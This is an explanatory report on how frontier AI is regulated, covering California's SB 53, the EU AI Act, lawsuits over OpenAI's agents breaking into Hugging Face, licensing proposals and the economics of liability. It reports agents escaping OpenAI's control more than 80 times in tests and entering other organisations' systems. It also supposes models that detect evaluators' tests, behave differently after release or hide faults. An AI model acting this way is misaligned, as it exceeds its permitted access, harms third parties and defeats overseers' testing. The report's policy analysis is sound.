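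OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, then asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would closely fit the Hugging Face attack but might not cover the next incident, a common problem with amending a precise rule after an accident.

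Amending the law is also slow by design. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the thresholds each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to make them. In September 2026, Wiener and the lead sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves. They said AI's advances were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

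There is still a strong case for a fixed threshold, because developers can apply it before they act. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether people can know before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on the number of computing operations does well on both criteria. One based on what the model can do would track danger better, but nobody could apply it with confidence until the model existed. Legislators who want the predictability that Hayek valued have to accept a threshold that covers some safe models and misses some dangerous ones, though they can reduce these errors by revising the number more often.

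### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines general duties with powers over individual models. Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. Their providers must also test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duty to reduce risks goes beyond SB 53, which requires a company to describe and follow whatever precautions it has chosen.

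The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The model in the example used thirty times as many. If the developer intends to offer the model in the EU, it must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. As in the American states, the developer can then release the model without waiting for approval.

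The difference is in what the Commission can do afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. So the first official who can say no to the developer in the example is in Brussels, and can normally do so only after the model is on the market.

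The Commission also has more freedom to correct a bad threshold. It can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This discretion helps the rules cover the right models but makes them somewhat less predictable. A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, though a challenge does not automatically suspend them.

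### Older law in the courts

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit relies on two older and much broader bodies of law than SB 53, and does not depend on whether the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident. SB 53 provides that its duties add to those under other laws.

The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that harms a whole community, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International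 Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint alleges that agents slipped out of OpenAI's control more than 80 times during tests, a count that the company itself gave to state lawyers. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

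According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company also says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. They could owe far more if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer. But the more important request is for an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models. The judge would be applying a general law, but would also be deciding what precautions one company must take, much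 as an agency does.

Four days earlier, on 12 November, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI by building systems they cannot control. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. They also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

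The nonprofits face obstacles that the Attorney General does not. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. These groups say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association suing the insurer Aetna. The remedy is a harder problem. A judge would have to define "more capable", supervise five companies and justify stopping all their frontier work, including projects with good containment, largely because of harm that has not yet happened. The plaintiffs can answer that the companies' own leaders have warned of catastrophe, and that no court could repair one afterwards.

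No court appears to have ruled on the merits of either suit by early December 2026. Florida has asked for something between what the two suits seek. It sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a motion still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the judge grants the motion, OpenAI will need outside oversight to develop new models, even though no legislature has created an overseer.

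## How would a licensing agency for frontier AI work?

No US statute requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Most proposals for such a requirement date from 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, quotes this testimony.

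Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate, and they thought it might be too burdensome for the models of 2023. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, set out a full licensing procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. No government has adopted either design.

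### From application to release

The company in the earlier example plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in February 2028. Under Salvador's design, it starts by reporting how much computing power it intends to use, whereas the state laws did not require it to tell anyone about the run. Any project above 10^26 operations enters the full procedure, and officials can also bring in a smaller one if its design is unusual. A board of officials and independent machine-learning experts then takes charge of the case.

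Next the company applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training data, the schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. It must also forecast how capable the model will be at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. The forecast determines how strict the precautions have to be. Companies have a reason to be accurate, because guessing too high means paying for security they don't need, and guessing too low means they may have to stop partway through training.

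Officials would be involved this early because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, thieves could steal a model before its release, and a company's own staff often use it by then. Some companies may never release their best model and may use it only to develop other products.

During training, the company would test saved copies of the model and compare the results with its forecast. The board could halt the run if the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through and the company expected it to improve much more. Meanwhile, the agency and the company would list everything the company must prove before release, a list Salvador calls the certification basis. Most of the requirements would come from a published code, and the agency would add special conditions for whatever is new about the model.

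In May, the company's testers find that the model can give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. In California, New York and Illinois, the company decides how to respond under its own framework. Under Salvador's design, the board could add a special condition, such as requiring the model to refuse these requests even when skilled attackers try to trick it. The company runs the experiments and argues that the results meet each requirement. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments without saying in advance which ones, and can run its own private tests.

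If the evidence falls short, the company can supply more, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release, perhaps only to biology laboratories the company has vetted. The license lists the allowed uses, and every other use is illegal. After release, the company must report incidents, admit inspectors, and retest the model as new tools make it more capable. The agency can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the license. Revocation would work well for a model that customers use through the company's computers, but not for one whose weights are already public.

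How predictable the process is depends mostly on the special conditions. The company can read the published code before it spends any money, but it learns the special conditions only after training has begun. Aircraft makers face the same arrangement. The FAA attached 32 special conditions to the Airbus A380, but these supplemented a code with thousands of requirements. A new AI agency would start with few requirements in its code, so it would have to put much more into the special conditions.

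### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual model for putting the burden of proof on the company. In 1937, a drug company sold a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Drug trials also proceed in phases, with the results of each shaping the next, which would suit AI because its abilities grow step by step.

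In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that the comparison with drug approval fails because a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a language model faces an almost endless range of inputs and uses. The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent. Drugs are also easier to recall. In 1937, inspectors tracked down all 234 gallons of the medicine that remained, but nobody could track down every copy of a model's published weights.

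Aviation contributes precise, published requirements that can be checked by testing. Emergency lights, for instance, must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer's data. Salvador notes that, as of 2024, two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year, although pilot training, air traffic control and crash investigation also contributed to this record. Aviation's requirements draw on decades of experience with aircraft and their failures. AI has no comparable record, and most tests of ability become too easy for new models within a few years. Aviation certification is also vulnerable to pressure. Salvador recounts that Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems.

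Nuclear regulation separates permission to build from permission to operate, which is close to the distinction between training and release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, also draw on the nuclear requirement that reactors include features to prevent accidents. For AI, these might include keeping training computers off the internet and preventing the weights from leaving the building. But a reactor may run for decades, so a review lasting several years is short compared with its useful life, while a similar review could outlast a model's usefulness. Salvador treats nuclear power as a warning about overregulation, but acknowledges that some blame its decline partly on weak growth in electricity generation.

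### The bill in Congress

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, and for a public database of models and incidents. Two years later they introduced a more modest bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), known as S. 2938. It gives the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it creates no licensing body.

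Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a system, which includes publishing its weights, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. If the company in the example refused to comply for a year, it would owe at least $365 million, about 18% of its revenue.

However, the bill does not require a model to pass the tests before release. If the department found that a company's model could help make a biological weapon, it would report this to the company and recommend precautions, but the company could release the model anyway. In that respect S. 2938 is closer to compulsory inspection than to a licence. It could still work like a licence in practice, because it sets no deadline for the tests and no limit on how often officials may ask for more material, so officials could use either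 to delay a release.

Congress would keep control of the larger decisions. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. These limits would protect developers from an agency that gradually extends its own powers. But if dangerous models began to appear below 10^26 operations, officials would have to wait for legislation before testing them.

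The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action by June 2026. That month the White House chose a voluntary review and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that what followed was voluntary only in name.

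### China's filing system

China already has a permission system for AI services offered to the public. It began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Platforms whose algorithms could influence public opinion had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. Formally, this was registration after launch, and officials had thirty working days to record a complete filing or say what was missing.

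In 2023, seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services. Article 17 requires services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. The Measures also require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory can train and study a model without this clearance. Salvador's design would not allow that above the threshold.

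In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, a commentary for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) claims that Chinese regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. This is largely right about the result. Article 17 does not mention a licence, but Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public only at the end of August 2023, after regulators had cleared them.

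The idea of a slow drift is less convincing. Companies were waiting for clearance within weeks of the Interim Measures taking effect, and the published text included both the security assessment and the political standard from the start. The main change came between the 2022 and 2023 rules, and the government made it openly. Officials do seem to have added the power to keep a service waiting, which the text does not clearly grant.

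Loesel fears the same in Washington, where a condition about cyberweapons under one president could become one about unwelcome opinions under the next. American judges can strike down a condition that the agency's statute does not authorise, but a company that loses money every week its model stays unreleased may accept an unlawful condition rather than sue.

### Legal hurdles in the United States

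An American president could not easily create a licensing agency without Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine and held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it push the industry from coal to other sources of energy. Two years later, in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

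Mark and Scher are certain that AI licensing would raise a major question, and they find no existing statute clear enough to support it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, but the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher consider it too risky a basis for restricting models. The major questions doctrine would also limit what officials could do under S. 2938. The bill clearly authorises testing, but an Energy Secretary would struggle to find clear wording in it that allowed them to block a cooperative developer because its model had tested badly.

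Even with a good statute, the agency might be too slow. A White House office can take 90 days to review a major draft rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the same office can spend another 90 days on the final version. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Getting approval to send developers a standard questionnaire can take more than 200 days. The company in the example discovered a dangerous ability about three months after starting its training run.

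An agency can skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, and Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of the ordinary procedure. Courts interpret good cause narrowly, though, and one blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because the government had misused the exception. Exemptions would also take away researchers' chance to object to a rule that stops harmless work.

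The agency could also move quickly by attaching a special condition to one company's licence, which does not require a new rule. The slower rulemaking is, the more officials will be tempted to rely on such conditions, which are the least predictable part of the system.

Applicants can also claim due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Mark and Scher think this poses little threat to licensing, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and from what point. The wording of the statute matters a good deal. If the agency must license every model that meets published conditions, a company that claims to meet them has a strong case for a hearing. If the agency merely may do so, the case is much weaker. Once a company holds a licence, it can usually demand a hearing before losing it. The hardest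 case would be a company that had permission to train, spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and was then refused permission to release. (Free-speech challenges are a separate problem.)

### Objections and replies

The law professor John McGinnis responded to Altman's proposal in Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*. He thought that any licensing agency would have to choose between a detailed code that would soon become outdated and a vague standard that would give officials enormous discretion. Under a vague standard, investors would avoid research that the agency might unpredictably shut down. He also thought officials would tend to refuse licenses, because they get much more blame for disasters than for lost discoveries.

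Salvador proposes combining a published code for familiar dangers with special conditions for new ones, and making the code more specific over time, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. This would gradually reduce the uncertainty but would help the first applicants little. McGinnis also argued that the gravest dangers were distant and that regulators should wait until they understood them better. That position was easier to defend in 2023 than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Containment checks before training are meant to prevent such accidents, but inspectors might not have spotted the flaw in the test environment.

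Lyons objects that a certificate would give people a false sense of security, because an agency cannot declare a model safe if developers cannot predict their own models' failures. This is a good argument against certifying that a model is safe in general, but a weaker one against a licence that records only that a model passed certain tests and may be used in certain ways. Lyons prefers to rely on companies' own caution, reinforced by lawsuits, and cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public after finding that it could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities. But that outcome depended on one company's judgement, and a licensing law is meant to stop a developer that finds the same ability and releases the model anyway. Salvador doubts that the prospect of lawsuits would deter such a developer, because negligence would be hard to prove and the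 damage could exceed everything the company owns.

Lyons also suspects that established companies stand to gain, since they can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. Salvador considers this a minor problem, because the procedure would cover only the largest projects and the agency could subsidise newcomers. Anderljung and colleagues take it more seriously and want the law designed to counter it.

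By Salvador's own figures, the problem could become serious. In 2024, training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations cost more than $150 million. The computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy was doubling about every two years. If both trends lasted four years, an equally capable model would need a sixty-fourth of the operations, each at a quarter of the price. It would cost about $600,000, roughly in line with a forecast Salvador cites of $1 million by 2028. It would also use only about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold, and so need no licence. If the agency lowered the threshold to cover such models, it would have to start licensing small firms and university groups, which are least able to afford the process. Salvador suggests lighter duties for smaller models, but counts the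 problem among five "deep" ones that could prevent licensing from working.

Delay is another of the five. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even as it approved many more, so agencies can get faster with practice. But Salvador thought no AI developer's lead lasted longer than a year, so 11 months would still be far too long. Reviews can go faster if the agency has enough experts. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 specialists, but only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, according to a survey Salvador cites.

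Companies might also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out when an employee defied instructions and told them. An AI developer could submit one model for testing and deploy another, or secretly use an unapproved model inside the company, which Salvador regards as one of the hardest violations to prevent. Some models may behave well in tests and differently afterwards without anyone at the company intending it. The agency would not expose such a model by repeating the company's experiments if the model could also detect the agency's tests.

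## When is asking permission first worth its cost?

A permission requirement delays every model it covers, including the harmless ones. A state can avoid that delay by letting developers go ahead and making them pay for harm they cause (liability). Under strict liability, a developer pays whenever its model causes harm. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took too little care. The case for also requiring permission depends on how careful liability alone would make developers.

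### Shavell's four factors

The legal economist Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983 working paper, published in a journal in 1984), identified four factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. "Regulation" here includes general safety standards as well as licences, so the comparison is mainly between the state acting before harm and acting after it.

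A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the argument into mathematics. A company spends x on precautions. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. But if the company has assets y, and victims sue with probability q, it will minimise

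x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

because it cannot pay out more than it owns. If victims always sue and the company can pay in full, the two sums are identical and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the company spends too little.

Regulators can order companies to spend more on safety, but Shavell assumes they cannot see how much harm each company could do. They therefore set one standard to suit the average company, which is too strict for the safe ones and too lax for the dangerous ones. Shavell found that it is usually best to combine regulation with liability. Regulators can then set a lower standard than they would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If companies have very few assets or little chance of being sued, liability adds nothing. Regulators can try to get the information they lack by reviewing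 each case, but one drawback is that this delays the developer.

### How the factors apply to frontier AI

Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability over advance approval. The law professor Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that regulators have to estimate a model's risk before anything goes wrong, whereas a jury can see how it failed. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that approval also requires regulators to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones in advance. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), even sophisticated advance review cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. But liability also depends on the developer's foresight, because a company will not spend money to prevent a harm it cannot foresee, however large the damages would be.

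Liability may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, as Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A test that reveals a danger could later help a victim prove negligence. This is a serious objection to relying on developers' superior knowledge, and it favours an agency that can demand the tests. Such an agency would not need to know as much as the company. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for those practices.

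Whether a developer could pay for a disaster it caused depends on the size of the damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, several start-ups probably could not, and it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. The start-ups' finances were volatile, and Trout expected that they would eventually be able to pay either easily or not at all. Trout considered $20 billion small relative to the assets of most of the leading companies. It seems unlikely that any of them could pay $1 trillion, especially since a disaster would also lower their share price.

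Weil's solution is to make companies pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the ordinary award. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples, and that existing law requires malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove.

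Other proposals spread the cost. One in Lawfare, an online legal publication, would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours compulsory catastrophe insurance from a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither get a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its model. This would still be a permission system, but an insurer would decide instead of an official.

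Victims may not sue at all. In an example from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, and the victim never learns that AI was involved. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts struggle to establish what caused an injury even when doctors supervise the AI directly. An attack on one identifiable company, such as Hugging Face, is much easier to trace. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes a standard remedy, which is to multiply damages by four if injurers have to pay only a quarter of the time. But larger damages make it more likely that the company cannot pay.

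Shavell concluded that governments should directly regulate many activities that threaten health or the environment, because the harm is often too large to pay for or too hard to trace to its source. The worst AI risks have at least one of these features.

Liability has lower administrative costs because courts spend money only after harm occurs, while an agency spends it on every applicant. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter from the US National Academy of Engineering, therefore considers lawsuits better suited to very unlikely events. Lawsuits are still expensive. Shavell cites estimates that they consume a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. With so few frontier developers, an agency's salaries would matter less than delays in approving safe models.

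### A worked example

In this invented example, a company plans to release a model with a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A $0.5 billion precaution would cut that chance to 1%, avoiding $1 billion of expected harm for a net gain to society of $0.5 billion. But the company has only $10 billion in assets, which limits what it can pay in damages. The precaution would therefore reduce its expected liability by only $0.1 billion, so it skips the precaution. The company would need $50 billion in assets to break even on the precaution, or $100 billion if victims had only a 50% chance of making it pay.

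Now suppose an agency reviews every model above a threshold, identifies the risky ones and makes their developers take the precaution. Each review costs $0.3 billion in delay, whether or not the model is risky. If six out of ten models are risky, the precautions gain $3 billion and the delays cost $3 billion. Review therefore pays only if more than 60% of the reviewed models are risky. The break-even share is the cost of delay per model divided by the net gain per risky model:

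| | Delay cost per model | Net gain per risky model | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | 60% |
| Faster review | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | 20% |
| $200 billion disaster | $0.3 billion | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| $1 trillion disaster | $0.3 billion | $9.5 billion | About 3% |

A better threshold makes the 60% figure easier to reach without changing it. Suppose developers release 20 models a year and six are risky. Reviewing all 20 gains $3 billion and costs $6 billion. A threshold that covers only eight models, including five of the risky ones, gains $2.5 billion and costs $2.4 billion. Review then gains slightly more than it costs, although one risky model goes unreviewed.

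A general law might do better. Suppose a statute orders every developer above the threshold to take the precaution, without any review. Developers waste $0.5 billion on each safe model, but nobody has to wait. If seven out of ten models are risky, the statute produces a net gain of $2 billion, compared with $0.5 billion under the agency. With the original numbers, the statute does better than the agency whenever enough models are risky for review to be better than no regulation. If review costs only $0.1 billion, the agency does better than both the statute and no regulation when between 20% and 80% of the models are risky. So individual review is most useful when it is fast and the models differ widely in risk.

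### Rules and standards

The statute in the example works only if legislators can identify the right precaution in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed when doing so is worth the effort. Rules are harder to write because somebody has to work out the answers before anyone acts. Standards are harder to use because each company has to guess what a court will decide, and each court has to work out the answer. Precise rules are therefore worth writing when the same conduct recurs often, as with speed limits. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

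Frontier AI involves far less repetition than driving. Only about five companies would be top-tier developers under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a precise testing protocol costs $30 million more to write than a vague duty of care, and saves $2 million each time a company or court has to apply the law. The protocol pays for itself after 15 uses. Five companies that each release four models a year would reach 15 uses in nine months. If new abilities make the protocol obsolete within six months, the vague duty is cheaper.

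Requiring permission falls between setting a rule and setting a standard. Before a model is released, officials examine it and decide what its developer must do. They don't have to write rules for abilities that may never appear, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit to find out what "reasonable care" meant. This is a good argument for individual review of rare and very dangerous models, where a court's answer would come too late, but a much weaker one for routine releases that resemble earlier ones.

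### Irreversible harm

Kaplow's and Shavell's analyses treat harm as a cost that people can weigh against other costs, and liability works only if someone survives to collect damages. As Weil acknowledges in *Your AI Breaks It?*, nobody could sue over human extinction or after a disaster that destroyed the legal system. The threat of damages or a fine afterwards would therefore give a company no further reason to avoid such a disaster. To deal with such harms directly, the state has to act before they happen.

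Irreversibility can also justify waiting when the possible disaster is smaller. If people cannot undo a choice and expect to learn more soon, keeping the choice open has value. In another invented case, a model would bring $4 billion in benefits but has a 10% chance of being a dangerous type, which would have a 20% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The overall chance of disaster is 2%, so releasing the model now would gain $2 billion on average. A review that costs $0.3 billion and reveals the model's type would let officials release only the safe type, for an average gain of $3.3 billion.

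The extra $1.3 billion depends on the assumptions that officials learn something from the review and that they cannot recall a dangerous model in time. If they learned nothing, the delay would be a pure loss. If they could recall the model in time, they could allow its release first and learn from its use. The case for review before release is therefore strongest for published weights, which nobody can recall.

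Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a patient who dies before a new treatment arrives cannot benefit from it. Treating extinction as an almost unlimited loss creates a further problem, because it lowers the break-even share in the earlier example almost to zero. Officials could then justify reviewing every large training run by citing a probability that nobody can estimate. Weil replies that any programme to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly.

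### Benefits to others and officials' incentives

The worked example also leaves out people who would benefit from a model without paying for it. If each delay costs them $0.3 billion on top of the developer's $0.3 billion, the total exceeds the $0.5 billion gained from a risky model, and review is never worthwhile. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it lets courts take such benefits into account. Weil would keep strict liability and reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A drawback of negligence, particularly for risky research, is that a company that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell's analysis implies that such a company has too little reason to run fewer dangerous experiments.

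Regulation can also encourage valuable work. If victims could not sue a company that had passed a review, the company might go ahead with a useful project that it would otherwise abandon for fear of a mistaken verdict. But van der Merwe and colleagues caution legislators about granting this protection, because regulators make mistakes too and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to do more than the regulations require.

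Shavell assumes that regulators try to minimise the total cost to society. Real officials may care more about avoiding blame for a disaster, or may come under the influence of the companies they regulate. With the original numbers, reviewing 100 models to find ten risky ones would bring $5 billion in benefits and cost $30 billion. Officials who expected blame for a disaster but none for delay might insist on the reviews anyway.

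### Which omission matters most

Van der Merwe and colleagues emphasise harms too large for any company to pay for, and would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. In a more recent article, Ramakrishnan also calls for regulation in advance, partly because liability discourages companies from looking for dangers. Trout thinks competition and overconfidence matter more than limited assets, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If Trout is right, larger damages would achieve less than Weil hopes.

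Weil worries more that regulators can enforce known precautions but cannot easily make companies invent better ones, when nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. Strict liability would reward a company for finding new precautions, but not for the full value of safety research that its rivals could also use. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability alone does not solve such problems.

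Weil also concedes that punitive damages for near misses work only if small failures are likely to come before large ones. The Hugging Face attack fits that pattern, since it exposed a dangerous failure without causing a catastrophe. But if a model concealed its faults until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier case in which a jury could award punitive damages.

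## What happened when the United States restricted AI models without a licensing law?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks, although it had no licensing law. Officials used export control law, which exists mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. They then asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to hold back a model. Critics call the result "de facto licensing", meaning that companies need official approval in practice.

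### The voluntary order

Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos's hacking abilities prompted White House officials to draft an executive order. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review would become a licensing regime.

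On 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which developers and officials would select together. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

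Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limit covers only the powers in that section, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The order gives nobody a right to sue if officials ignore it. The Commerce Department could therefore turn to export law ten days later without contradicting the order's text, although doing so plainly contradicted the impression the order gave.

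### The shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

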